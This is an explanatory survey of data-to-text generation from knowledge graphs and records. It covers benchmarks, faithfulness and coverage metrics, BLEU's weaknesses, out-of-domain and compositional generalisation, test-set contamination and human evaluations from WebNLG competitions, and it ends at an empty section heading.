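# Data-to-text generation on unseen domains: how systems fail and how entailment metrics measure faithfulness

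## What is data-to-text generation, and when is a text faithful to its data?

Data-to-text generation is the task of writing prose that expresses the content of structured data. The input may be a table row, a JSON record (named fields with their values) or part of a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between things). Researchers have built such systems to write sports news, explain records to lay readers and produce replies in dialogue systems. Older systems needed new hand-written rules for each application. Most current ones learn from examples instead, so it is unclear how they will handle records from fields the examples don't cover.

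Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning*, introduce the task with three facts from DBpedia, a knowledge base built from the structured parts of Wikipedia:

- (John E Blaha, occupation, fighter pilot)
- (John E Blaha, birthPlace, San Antonio)
- (John E Blaha, birthDate, 1942-08-26)

Each line is a triple, made up of a subject, a property and an object. Triples that share an entity form a graph. A dataset's schema is the properties it uses, together with its structure. A correct text for this graph is "John E Blaha, born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942, worked as a fighter pilot."

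Even this sentence takes several decisions. The writer has to find words for the property "occupation", use "born" once for two facts, name Blaha only once and fit everything into a single sentence. Specialists call these choices microplanning. They also depend on the shape of the graph. Three facts about one man suit a list of things he did, while a chain of facts (an astronaut flew a mission, an agency operated the mission) suits a relative clause.

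### What the model reads

A language model reads a string, so a program has to flatten the graph first. This step is linearisation. With a marker in front of each part of a triple, the Blaha graph becomes:

> HEAD John E Blaha RELATION occupation TAIL fighter pilot HEAD John E Blaha RELATION birthPlace TAIL San Antonio HEAD John E Blaha RELATION birthDate TAIL 1942-08-26

The capitals here stand in for the short symbols that developers normally use. *Promoting Graph Awareness in Linearized Graph-to-Text Generation* (2020) defines this step as a function l that turns the graph g into a text x = l(g), from which an off-the-shelf string-to-string model generates the output. Many such functions exist for any one graph, since three triples can be put in six orders and seven triples in 5,040. A model trained on only one order may memorise it, so *ReGen* (2021) added shuffled copies of the graphs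 to its training data.

The first main kind of system is a fine-tuned encoder-decoder, usually T5 or BART. The encoder turns the input into a numerical representation, and the decoder writes the output from it word by word, left to right (Gardent, Belz and colleagues, *Verbalising Knowledge Graphs into Multiple Languages*). The makers of T5 and BART first trained them on huge amounts of ordinary text, T5 to fill in missing stretches and BART to restore damaged passages. A data-to-text developer then trains the model further on pairs of linearised graphs and human-written texts. Leonardo Ribeiro and colleagues did this with both models in *Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation* (2020), after adding the three markers to the models' vocabulary. *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task* (Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues, 2020) reports that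 the six best-ranked English systems in that year's WebNLG challenge, a shared competition on this task, all fine-tuned T5, BART or BART's multilingual version.

The alternative is to prompt a large language model without changing its weights. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5 mini and several open models the linearised graph, a page of instructions and three worked examples, chosen automatically from the training set for their similarity to the input graph. The instructions were necessary because GPT-5 mini, when simply asked to generate text from the graph, often mistook the markers for names and wrote about an "Entity H", or added comments on its own answer. Oddly, the final prompt states that relations are undirected. This is harmless for "Blaha's birthplace is San Antonio", but many relations do have a direction,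 and the same researchers count a reversed one as an error.

### Three benchmark collections

The Blaha example comes from WebNLG. A program drew connected graphs of one to seven triples from DBpedia, and crowdworkers wrote the texts. Before the writing began, the organisers replaced unclear property names, changing "crew1up" to "commander", for example. The workers wrote sentences for single triples, then merged them into texts for larger graphs. Five other workers judged each merged text, and the organisers dropped it if three of them objected on any one criterion, which removed 8.7% of the texts. By the first competition, described in *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017), the set held 25,298 pairs of data and text, with 373 properties from 15 categories such as Astronaut, Airport and Food. The organisers kept some categories out of the training data, so WebNLG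 can test how a system handles subjects it was not trained on. It cannot test long documents, and its edited property names are easier to interpret than those in a raw database.

E2E covers one domain, restaurants, with eight possible attributes: name, type of venue, food, price range, customer rating, area, a nearby landmark and whether the place suits families. In *The E2E Dataset*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017) collected about 50,000 texts for records with three to eight of these attributes. The small schema makes errors easy to count, because a script can search each text for the few ways of expressing each attribute. However, the human texts don't always match their records. The writers worked from pictures and could skip whatever seemed unimportant. In a sample of 50 pairs, 22% of the texts left out something in the record and 18% added something. In one E2E sample printed in *Impact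 of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026), the record describes a cheap pub with English food, and the human text adds a dish and a price that aren't in the record, "delicious Tuscan Beef" at £10.50.

In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) repaired this by keeping the texts and changing the records to match them, using a script that recognises attributes by pattern. They checked 200 pairs from the resulting dataset, Cleaned E2E, by hand and still found mistakes in 39.

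*DART* (Zhang, Radev and colleagues, 2020) combines WebNLG 2017 and Cleaned E2E with newly annotated Wikipedia tables, all converted to triples. Restaurant records are easy to convert because the restaurant's name becomes the subject of every triple. For tables, annotators had to decide which column depends on which. In a table of sports teams, for example, the stadium column depends on the team column, which gives the triple (Amsterdam Admirals, stadium, Olympisch Stadion).

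About 85% of DART's 82,191 pairs come from WebNLG and E2E, which qualifies its reputation as an open-domain benchmark. The variety comes from the tables. One of the four table batches has 2,008 distinct properties, compared with 347 in the WebNLG part and seven in the E2E part. DART is therefore a good test of breadth, as long as its average score is not read as a score on tables. It is also not an independent test for a system trained on WebNLG.

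Priyanka and colleagues chose DART because its texts match their data closely, whereas *Mind the Labels* (2022) excludes it for its "many noisy relations". Both judgments can be right, since a text may match its triples well even if the property names, many of which come from column headers, are unclear.

### Faithfulness, coverage and three kinds of error

WebNLG's judges had to say, among other things, whether a text contained "all and only the information from the data". Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, use the same standard, and it contains two separate demands. A text is faithful if it states *only* what the data supports. Its coverage is the share of the input facts that it expresses:

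coverage = input facts expressed ÷ input facts given

Faithfulness and coverage do not imply each other. An empty text is perfectly faithful but has zero coverage. A text that states all three Blaha facts and invents a fourth has full coverage but is unfaithful.

Priyanka and colleagues turn coverage and faithfulness into yes/no questions. For coverage, they ask whether the text describes each triple. For faithfulness, they ask whether the graph supports every stated fact, whether names and values are right, and whether each relation is correct and runs in the right direction. The three basic errors look like this on the Blaha graph.

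| Text | Coverage | Faithful | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| John E Blaha, born on 26 August 1942, worked as a fighter pilot. | 2 of 3 | yes | omission |
| The astronaut John E Blaha, born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942, worked as a fighter pilot. | 3 of 3 | no | hallucination |
| John E Blaha, born on 26 August 1942, lived in San Antonio and worked as a fighter pilot. | 3 of 3, or 2 of 3 on a strict count | no | semantic drift |

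The omission is the simplest: the birthplace is missing, and everything that remains is correct.

The hallucination is a more awkward case, because Blaha really was an astronaut. But faithfulness is about whether the text matches the data, and the three triples contain nothing about space flight. Plausible additions like this are called unsupported elaboration. A model trained on a lot of text will often add things that are true, but they still count as errors because a reader who takes the text as an account of the record would believe the record contains them. Conversely, if DBpedia had the wrong birth date, a faithful text would repeat it.

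A hallucination can also be a wrong value. If the text had said Blaha was born in San Diego, it would have both added an unsupported city and omitted the true one. To avoid counting this as two errors, Dušek and colleagues count wrong values separately. Their slot error rate is the total number of added, missing and wrong attributes divided by the number of attributes in the record.

Semantic drift is harder to see. The last text contains all three objects (the date, the city and the occupation), so a search for names and values would find no error. But the city is a place of birth in the data and a place of residence in the text. Priyanka and colleagues found real cases of the same type: "plays for" where the graph had only "club", "official language" for "language" and "county seat" for "largest city". Drift also makes faithfulness and coverage harder to separate. When the researchers compared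 LLM judges (language models prompted to find errors) with their own annotation, some of the triples that the judges reported as missing were in the text but expressed wrongly.

There is no sharp line between drift and paraphrase. Dušek and Kasner found E2E outputs that expressed "less than £20" as "cheap" and described a restaurant that is not family-friendly as "adult-only". Their automatic check, which relies on an entailment model (a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another), rejected both. Most people would probably accept "cheap" and hesitate over "adult-only", and any error rate for drift depends on such judgments.

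### When leaving a fact out is no error

Coverage matters only if the text is supposed to express everything in its data. In WebNLG, a program has already chosen the facts, and the system must express all of them. A match report is based on a full table of statistics, and a report that included every number would be a bad one. The system therefore also has to select content, and leaving out a fact may be the right choice. Dušek and Kasner point out that an evaluator can check only for hallucinations when the generator chooses the facts itself, but can check for both hallucinations and omissions when there is a list of selected facts to compare against.

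E2E falls between the two. Novikova and colleagues wanted systems to learn from the human writers which attributes to skip, but the baseline they tested penalised any output that skipped one, and later work on the cleaned data counts every missing attribute as a mistake. Reporting an omission rate on E2E therefore assumes the stricter reading of the task, in which the text must mention every attribute.

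### Why BLEU misses wrong facts

For most of the field's history, the standard score has been BLEU. For each sequence length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of sequences in the generated text that also occur in human reference texts. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score of texts that are shorter than the reference.

BLEU can score a false sentence above a correct one. If the only reference is "John E Blaha, born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942, worked as a fighter pilot", a text that changes "San Antonio" to "San Diego" still matches 15 of 16 words, 13 of 15 pairs, 11 of 14 triplets and 9 of 13 runs of four, ignoring punctuation. Its BLEU score is about 82 out of 100. A correct paraphrase would be "The fighter pilot John E Blaha is a native of San Antonio whose date of birth is 26 August 1942." It shares 11 of its 20 words with the reference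 but no run of four, and because BLEU's mean multiplies the four shares, its score is zero. Real evaluations reduce this problem by pooling thousands of sentences and using several references per input, but matching the reference wording still raises the score more than getting the facts right.

BLEU can also miss omissions when it is used to compare whole systems. Dušek and colleagues trained TGen, a neural generator, once on the original E2E data and once on the cleaned version, and tested both on the original test set. The system trained on the original data scored slightly higher on BLEU (66.41 against 66.24), but its slot error rate was 4.27%, against 0.12% for the other. When the researchers read 100 outputs from each system, they found 22 missing facts in the first set and none in the second. One likely reason for the BLEU result is that the human references also omit facts, so an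 output with omissions can still match them well.

BLEU still partly reflects whether a text has the right meaning. Dušek and Kasner cite a correlation of 0.59 between BLEU and human ratings of meaning for the systems in the 2017 WebNLG competition. Those systems ranged from 7 to 45 BLEU, and such large differences are easier to detect. The raters also tended to mark down accurate texts for bad grammar, which probably raised the correlation too. The correlation is much weaker among the fluent systems of 2026. In the comparison by Priyanka and colleagues, BLEU and the other reference-based scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.92 with one another, but at only 0.06 to 0.36 with an LLM judge's faithfulness score.

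## What makes an input out-of-domain?

Systems can omit or invent facts on any input, including one that closely resembles the training examples. These errors should be more common on out-of-domain input, but researchers use that label for different situations, from a familiar kind of record about an unfamiliar person to a weather feed in a format that was absent from the training data. A system that handles one of these well may fail on another.

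Suppose a developer trains a system on DBpedia triples about astronauts, with one or two facts per example (an occupation, a birthplace or a birth date). The table lists inputs that would be new to this system, starting with those closest to its training data.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Combination of known properties | John E Blaha's occupation, birthplace and birth date in one graph |
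| Entity | (Sally Ride, birthPlace, Los Angeles), if no training example mentions Ride |
| Property | (John E Blaha, status, retired) |
| Category | (Atatürk Monument, designer, Pietro Canonica) |
| Source | (Bowditch crater, instance of, Lunar craters), from Wikidata |
| Format | Blaha's three facts as a JSON record or a CSV file |

When only the combination of facts is new, the system was trained on each kind of fact and just has to fit them together. A new entity is mostly a name to copy, although the text may need a pronoun and the data may not give the person's gender. Human writers also get such pronouns wrong. Nikiforovskaya and Gardent (2024), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph-to-text Generation Models for English and Russian*, hired translators to put WebNLG test texts into Russian, and the translators found English texts that called female scientists and politicians "he".

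A new property is harder, because the system has to work out its meaning from its name. A new category usually brings new entities and some new properties, but it usually includes familiar ones too. Scientists have birthplaces, for example, just as astronauts do. Wikidata, a volunteer-edited knowledge base, describes many of the same things as DBpedia but often names and arranges the facts differently. In the crater record, the type is stated as a separate fact with the property "instance of". A good text expresses that triple with a noun ("Bowditch is a lunar crater") and does not mention instances.

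The effect of format is hard to separate from that of other changes to the input. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) converted the WebNLG training graphs into CSV, JSON and Markdown before fine-tuning on them. In one graph, Abilene Regional Airport serves the city of Abilene, Texas, and Abilene is part of Texas. The CSV version has one row per triple, the JSON version nests the facts under each subject, and the Markdown version lists them under the airport's name. But the city also becomes "Abilene; Texas" in the CSV version, because commas already separate the columns, and "cityServed" becomes "city served" in the Markdown version, which is much closer to English. So if a system does worse on one format than on another, the brackets and commas may not be the reason. The problem is greater with real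 data. In QUINTD-1, a benchmark of records from public web services, the schema, format, length and writing task all differ from WebNLG.

### The WebNLG 2020 test set

Most research on unseen input uses the English test set of WebNLG 2020. The training data covers 16 categories, and the 1,779 test inputs fall into three parts:

- 490 seen inputs (28%), whose entities and properties all occur in the training data;
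- 393 inputs with unseen entities (22%);
- 896 inputs from unseen categories (50%), namely films, scientists and musical works.

Unseen categories account for half of any score on the whole test set, and two systems with the same average can perform very differently on the seen and unseen categories.

The "seen" and "unseen" labels are also imprecise. A seen graph has entities and properties that appear in the training data, but it may combine them in a new way. An input from an unseen category gets the same label whether most of its properties are known or none are. For their own test graphs from Wikidata, Nikiforovskaya and Gardent instead calculated what share of each graph's entities and properties was missing from the WebNLG training data.

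Whether an input is unseen also depends on the training set. Politicians and athletes were unseen categories in the 2017 WebNLG competition, but by 2020 the organisers had moved them into the training data, so scores on "unseen WebNLG" from different years are not comparable. The Russian training data covers only nine categories, so a graph about a city is out-of-domain for a Russian system but not for an English one.

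### Known properties in new combinations

No training set can cover every combination of properties. The 373 properties in WebNLG 2017 could form more than 69,000 pairs. Many of these would make no sense, such as a runway length with a birth date, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly as more properties are combined. The 18,101 training examples contain only 2,203 different combinations. Researchers call the ability to handle unseen combinations compositional generalisation.

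Xu, Titov and Lapata (2023), in *Compositional Generalization for Data-to-Text Generation*, limited the size of the training graphs to test how systems handle new combinations of familiar properties. They used training sets with graphs of up to two, three, four and seven triples, the last being the full set. The test set always had graphs of one to seven triples, so a system trained on the smallest graphs had to combine familiar properties in larger groups than any in its training data. A second series of training sets kept only one example of each combination.

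They fine-tuned T5-base on each set and used Dušek and Kasner's entailment check to find the share of texts with no omission and no hallucination:

| Training data | Examples | Error-free, seen categories | Error-free, unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 triples | 7,712 | 43.9% | 43.4% |
| Up to 3 triples | 11,350 | 68.1% | 56.9% |
| Up to 4 triples | 14,744 | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| Up to 7 triples | 18,101 | 78.3% | 67.7% |
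| Up to 7 triples, one example per combination | 2,203 | 78.4% | 64.3% |

(In the paper's main text, two "unseen" columns repeat figures from the seen categories. The appendix gives the correct ones.)

On seen categories, T5 did as well with 2,203 varied examples as with all 18,101, and far better than with 7,712 examples with small graphs. The variety and size of the graphs evidently mattered more than the number of examples. The table also shows that distance from the training data is a poor guide to difficulty. With full training data, T5 scored about 11 points lower on new categories than on seen ones. Limiting the training graphs to two triples lowered its score on seen categories by 34 points. The comparison is a little unfair, since only the seen categories have test graphs of six or seven triples, but the gap is large.

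After training on small graphs, T5 described a test graph of six facts about Buzz Aldrin in a single sentence that included only two, his birthplace and his place in the Apollo 11 crew. It had apparently learned that a text is one sentence with about two facts. It also combined facts incorrectly. Given that a monument stands in Turkey and that Istanbul is Turkey's largest city, it placed the monument in Istanbul, although the monument's name in the data includes the city of Izmir.

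### Writing one cluster at a time

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to split an unfamiliar graph into familiar pieces. A program first works out which properties human writers put in the same sentence, by matching each training triple to the sentence with which it has the highest BLEU score. Then it gives every pair of properties a weight. In the simplest version, this is

γ(i, j) = #(i, j) ÷ (#(i) + #(j))

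where #(i, j) is the number of sentences that express both properties and #(i) is the number of times property i occurs. If "occupation" occurs 30 times and "birthPlace" 50 times, and 20 sentences express both, the weight is 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. Two properties that always share a sentence get the maximum of 0.5.

For a test graph, a clustering algorithm starts with all the properties in one group and increases the number of groups until no group contains a pair with a weight below a threshold. T5 writes a sentence for each group, and the program joins the sentences. The weights come from counts in the training data, so any pair that includes an unseen property has a weight of zero. The researchers therefore also trained a small neural network to predict from two property names whether they belong in one sentence, and they refined a further version with reinforcement learning.

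After training on graphs of up to two triples, the neural version produced 75.1% error-free texts on seen categories, compared with 43.9% for plain T5, a gain of 31 percentage points (not 31%, as the abstract puts it). A baseline that grouped properties at random reached 69.0%, so most of the gain does not depend on learning which properties belong together. With the full training data, random grouping produced the most error-free texts (82.4%, against 78.3% for plain T5), but its BLEU score was ten points lower because the texts were less like human ones. T5 seems to become more faithful mainly because it has fewer facts to express at a time, and the learned groups seem to keep the text closer to what a person would write.

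On unseen categories, the version that uses only counts did best after training on the smallest graphs, with 77.2%. This result comes from a weakness in the program, which puts each new property in a sentence by itself because that property has zero weight with every other property. The resulting texts averaged 2.6 sentences, while human writers used 1.35.

Human raters confirmed both the reduction in omissions and the increase in repetition. They scored 30 outputs per system from 0 (bad) to 2 (good), all for graphs of five or more triples. Plain T5 scored 0.13 for omission and the reinforcement-learning version 1.67. T5 did better on repetition, scoring 2.0 against 1.1 for the cluster method. On the Aldrin graph, the cluster method expressed all six facts in three sentences that all began with "Buzz Aldrin".

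### Separating combination from size

In these splits, a graph with a new combination is usually also larger than any graph in training, so the 34 points could come from the new combination or the larger size. Xu and Wang (2024), in *SPOR*, tested the two separately, along with two other aspects of compositional generalisation. They fine-tuned six models on WebNLG and the cleaned E2E data, three older ones and three with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

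To test *systematicity*, the ability to handle new combinations, Xu and Wang built two training sets. Both contain every triple in the test set, with the same total number of occurrences and similar proportions of each triple. In one, no two triples from the test set occur in the same example, while the other contains such pairs (1,969 of them in the WebNLG version). To test *productivity*, the ability to handle larger inputs, they built one training set whose inputs have at most three triples and another that includes larger inputs, with the same total number of triples in each. The test inputs all have more than three triples. They repeated this with limits of four and five.

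They scored the texts with PARENT, which measures overlap with both the data and the references. The table shows how many points (out of 100) each model lost when its training data lacked the combinations or the larger inputs.

| Model | New combinations, WebNLG | New combinations, E2E | Larger inputs, WebNLG | Larger inputs, E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| T5-large | 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
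| GPT-2-large | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| T5-11B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Xu and Wang fairly conclude that all the models are deficient, but the losses are small. In the work of Xu and colleagues, the two-triple limit lowered T5-base's score by about eight points on the same metric. On WebNLG, every model lost more from unfamiliar size than from unfamiliar combinations, and the loss shrank to a fraction of a point for most models when the training graphs went up to five triples. So T5 probably collapsed in the earlier experiment mostly because the training graphs were very small. The E2E result for new combinations is less certain because it comes from only 156 test inputs.

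*Order invariance* means that a model's text stays faithful when the input facts are reordered. Xu and Wang gave each model every test graph in two random orders and counted how often both texts expressed exactly the input facts. On WebNLG, this happened for 99.1% of graphs with T5-11B and 90.6% with GPT-2-large. The order of facts in the text was less stable. Sorting the triples in the training data to match the human text can make this worse. Models trained this way tended to repeat the input order, whatever it was, and the share of graphs for which T5-large ordered the facts sensibly both times fell from 87% to 54%.

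The remaining aspect is *rule learnability*. A generator should copy names and numbers from the data, but a model that has only memorised the common ones may appear to do so. To test for this, Xu and Wang replaced names with "Entity 1" and numbers with "Value A". On E2E, BART-large copied the placeholders correctly in only 29% of texts, and in 58% it wrote an actual number, such as a price, that the input no longer contained. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B copied them correctly 99% of the time. On WebNLG, however, these larger models scored 78% to 80%, against 89% for T5-large, and they nearly always failed by leaving the placeholder out. Some of these failures may reflect the strangeness of the test more than an inability to copy, because "Entity 1" reads oddly in a sentence about a television series.

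SPOR tested only fine-tuned models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, and the field has since moved to prompted models. In 2026, fine-tuned systems still make more errors on large graphs, even when their training data includes graphs of every size. Priyanka and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare texts generated from graphs of one or two triples with texts generated from graphs of four or more. For T5-large, the share of texts with a missing triple rose from 3% to 27%, and the share with a faithfulness error rose from 8% to 26%. Errors increased much more slowly for prompted models.

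### When the model has read the web

A network trained from scratch only on WebNLG has never encountered an unseen property in any form. A pretrained model such as T5 has probably been trained on text about many of the people and places in the test set, since DBpedia's facts come from Wikipedia. The property "director" may be absent from the WebNLG training data, but it is one of the most common relations in writing about films. For a pretrained model, the new part is the triple's label and format.

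A prompted system has no fine-tuning data, so it may never have used the training set that separates the 490 seen inputs from the other 1,289. Seen inputs can still have some advantage if the prompt's worked examples come from that training set, as they did for Priyanka and colleagues. That set has closer examples for an input about an airport than for one about a film.

A record's familiarity also depends on the model. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, asked nine open models whether records about local Czech and Slovak matters were true, altered or fictional. The smallest models were right 33% to 36% of the time, about as often as random guessing, and the best, GPT OSS 120B, was right 54% of the time. The facts were deliberately obscure, so the models would probably recognise more of WebNLG. Familiarity does not always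 help. When an altered record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct historical year, 1620, which made the text unfaithful to the record.

### Test sets in the training data

A model's training data may also include the test set itself, which researchers call contamination. Public code repositories host WebNLG's graphs alongside the human-written texts, so a web crawl could collect both.

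A less obvious way for test data to reach a model is through the researchers who evaluate it. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on text typed into ChatGPT's web page, but not on text sent through its API. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the first year after ChatGPT's release and found that 90 had used the web page. Those papers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, and just over half of the datasets were exposed almost completely. Some of the papers had also included the correct answers.

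This is a count of what OpenAI could have used, and nobody outside the company knows what it did use. Neither WebNLG nor E2E is among the listed datasets, though both are old enough to have entered the training data through ordinary web crawls. Contamination tests are inconclusive because they usually check whether a model can reproduce benchmark items. Some services block output that matches their training data, and a model can benefit from training on a test set without being able to reproduce it.

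Controlled experiments show that contamination can raise scores. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained language models to a shared checkpoint, then continued training with and without translation test data, keeping the two runs otherwise nearly identical. Contamination made the models look better at translation than they were. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English-French models, reports that including complete benchmark test sets in the last part of training had a substantial effect on the final scores. It also notes that some benchmarks take their passages from open texts already in common pretraining collections, and recommends using different sources for training and testing. By that standard, WebNLG is a weak test of any model trained on Wikipedia, even if the model never saw the test file.

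Nobody has made a comparable measurement for WebNLG, so it is unknown how much contamination raises current models' scores on it, if at all. Contamination may also affect the evaluators. Priyanka and colleagues tested on DART and on the 2017 and 2020 editions of WebNLG, which share data, and they cannot rule out that their LLM judges had memorised parts of all three.

The safest response is to test on data that did not exist, or was not public, when the model was trained. For this reason, Kochelka and colleagues made new triples from questions about local knowledge. Nikiforovskaya and Gardent keep their test sets behind a web application that scores uploaded texts. This protects their Russian translations better than the English texts, because they selected the English texts from KELM, a public collection.

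## How much did systems fine-tuned on one dataset lose on new schemas?

Researchers usually measure the loss by training a system on WebNLG and comparing its scores on seen and unseen categories. The measured loss ranges from almost nothing to a complete collapse. Pretraining explains much of the variation, and so does the choice of measure, because BLEU often falls much further than human ratings.

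### Networks without pretraining

The first neural systems were trained from scratch only on WebNLG's roughly 18,100 training texts. In the 2017 competition, ADAPT, a network that generated text directly from the flattened graph, had the best BLEU score on seen categories, 60.59, but scored 10.53 on unseen categories.

Castro Ferreira et al. (2019), in *Neural data-to-text generation*, tested whether this end-to-end design was to blame. They compared it with a pipeline that makes the microplanning choices one at a time. It orders the triples, divides them into sentences, picks words for the properties, fills in the names, and then corrects the verbs and articles. The words for the properties form a template with numbered slots for the names. When a name is new, a program copies it from the data into its slot, whereas an end-to-end network has to write the name itself.

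The researchers built two versions of each design, one with a GRU, a network that reads the input one word at a time, and one with a Transformer, which can process the whole input at once. They also ran a non-neural pipeline that ordered and divided the triples at random, then picked a random template from the training data that fit them. For comparison, they included UPF-FORGe, a rule-based system from the 2017 competition. Crowdworkers rated how clearly each text expressed its data, from 1 to 7.

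| System | BLEU, seen | BLEU, unseen | Meaning, seen | Meaning, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end GRU | 57.2 | 6.3 | 5.21 | 3.03 |
| End-to-end Transformer | 50.8 | 5.9 | 5.15 | 3.81 |
| Pipeline, GRU | 55.8 | 38.6 | 5.48 | 4.67 |
| Pipeline, Transformer | 56.4 | 38.9 | 5.49 | 3.64 |
| Pipeline, random choices | 41.7 | 41.5 | 4.73 | 3.86 |
| UPF-FORGe (rules) | 40.9 | 35.7 | 5.35 | 5.24 |
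| Human texts | – | – | 5.80 | 5.63 |

On unseen categories, the random pipeline had the highest BLEU score, and both end-to-end networks scored more than 35 points below it. The random pipeline got this score even though it has no templates for properties absent from the training data and therefore skips those facts.

The neural steps inside the pipeline did not generalise well either. For 56% of graphs in seen categories, the GRU put the triples in an order that a human writer had used. On unseen categories the figure was 10%, compared with 35% for random ordering. A neural module for names was right 70% of the time on seen categories and 7% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for copying the name from the data. The pipeline's advantage on new domains probably came from its slots and copied names rather than from what the networks had learned.

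One of the unseen graphs describes the singer Ace Wilder with four facts: her occupation, birthplace, birth year and musical background. The GRU pipeline wrote "Ace Wilder, born in Sweden, performs as Songwriter", which leaves out her birth year and musical background. The end-to-end Transformer wrote "Test pilot Elliot See was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis", a sentence about an astronaut from the training categories. Two of the researchers read texts for 75 graphs, seen and unseen together, and found extra facts in 41% of the end-to-end GRU's texts and 53% of the end-to-end Transformer's, compared with 1% and 8% for the two neural pipelines.

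UPF-FORGe's human ratings barely fell on the categories that the neural networks had not seen in training. Those categories were not out-of-domain for UPF-FORGe, however, because its developers had written rules for every category.

### What T5 changed

*Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks* (Kale and Rastogi, 2020) fine-tuned four sizes of T5 on the same 2017 WebNLG data, with no pipeline and no special treatment of names. The unseen test categories add roughly 100 new properties. The strongest earlier system, DualEnc, uses one network to order the triples and another to write the text.

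| Model | Parameters | BLEU, seen | BLEU, unseen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualEnc | – | 63.4 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| T5-Small | 60 million | 62.6 | 38.8 | 23.8 |
| T5-Base | 220 million | 64.7 | 49.4 | 15.3 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 63.9 | 52.8 | 11.1 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 62.8 | 52.0 | 10.8 |

Model size made almost no difference on seen categories. On unseen ones, T5-Small, with 60 million parameters, did no better than the 2019 Transformer pipeline despite its pretraining, while T5-Base scored more than ten points higher than the pipeline.

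The human ratings are the more important result. Raters compared 500 texts per system, half of them from unseen categories, with the human references and decided whether each conveyed the same information. DualEnc's accuracy fell from 89.2% on seen categories to 66% on unseen ones. T5-Large's fell from 92% to 90%, or about five texts out of 250. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, though a real loss of several points is also possible with a sample this size. T5-Large lost 11 BLEU points on unseen categories, but the raters detected almost no loss of accuracy.

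Results on tables were less encouraging. In the ToTTo dataset, systems describe a few highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table, and half of the hidden test set consists of tables from outside the training domains. An earlier version of the same paper, Kale (2020), reports scores for each half. T5-3B scored 57.5 BLEU on the familiar tables and 41.4 on the others, a loss of 16 points. Its PARENT score, which also takes the table into account, fell from 62.6 to 54.2. An earlier system built from BERT, another pretrained model, lost 18 BLEU points and 12 PARENT points. On the development set, larger T5 models scored higher, but the BLEU gap stayed between 16 and 17 points at every size. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with training, since the unfamiliar tables could be harder to describe, but no human raters were asked to check this.

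### What human raters found in 2020

The WebNLG 2020 competition tested many fine-tuned systems on the same unseen data, and its human evaluation is the largest from this period. Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues (2020), in *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task*, sampled 178 graphs for English: 54 seen, 37 with unseen entities and 87 from unseen categories. Three crowdworkers rated each system's text for every graph on sliders from 0 to 100, including for data coverage (whether the text described all the properties in the data) and relevance (whether it described only those). Each table cell gives the score on seen inputs, then on unseen categories. BLEU was computed on the full test sets.

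| Entry | Built on | BLEU | Data coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI | T5 | 60.4 → 49.2 | 94.1 → 94.1 | 93.6 → 95.7 |
| bt5 (Google) | T5 | 61.1 → 44.0 | 94.5 → 93.5 | 95.2 → 95.2 |
| FBConvAI (Facebook) | BART | 61.3 → 46.2 | 93.5 → 92.8 | 93.1 → 93.6 |
| ORANGE-NLG | BART | 59.3 → 23.3 | 92.6 → 72.9 | 93.7 → 71.7 |
| NILC | BART | 56.2 → 16.2 | 94.4 → 72.2 | 96.3 → 73.6 |
| RALI | hand-written templates | 43.7 → 35.9 | 93.8 → 95.8 | 93.0 → 95.7 |
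| Human texts | – | – | 95.5 → 95.2 | 94.1 → 93.4 |

The best entries lost 11 to 17 BLEU points and kept their human ratings. The weaker ones lost about 20 to 23 points on both coverage and relevance, meaning their texts left out facts and added material that wasn't in the data. NILC had the highest relevance rating of all on seen inputs, so its results on familiar data did not predict the drop.

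Nikiforovskaya and Gardent write that the pretrained models in this competition were fluent but showed a noticeable drop in relevance and coverage on unseen data. This describes ORANGE-NLG and NILC much better than bt5 and FBConvAI, which they cite as examples of the fluent systems but which dropped by a point or less.

BART alone can't explain the collapse either, because FBConvAI used it too. FBConvAI's developers had added a training phase on about 17,000 sentences paired with automatically extracted relations, and had collected wordings for the properties. ORANGE-NLG collapsed even though its developers had pretrained BART on 57 million Wikipedia sentences and a noisy set of triples and texts. The competition was not designed to test which of these choices mattered.

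Crowdworkers gave the human texts about 95 out of 100 for coverage, which left little room for these ratings to separate good systems from very good ones. A sample of 87 texts will also miss rare errors. The organisers found that 21 unreliable raters had submitted about a quarter of the English judgments, and had to collect most of that data again. A rating near 94 therefore makes a collapse unlikely, but the system may still make mistakes.

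### New names in a familiar schema

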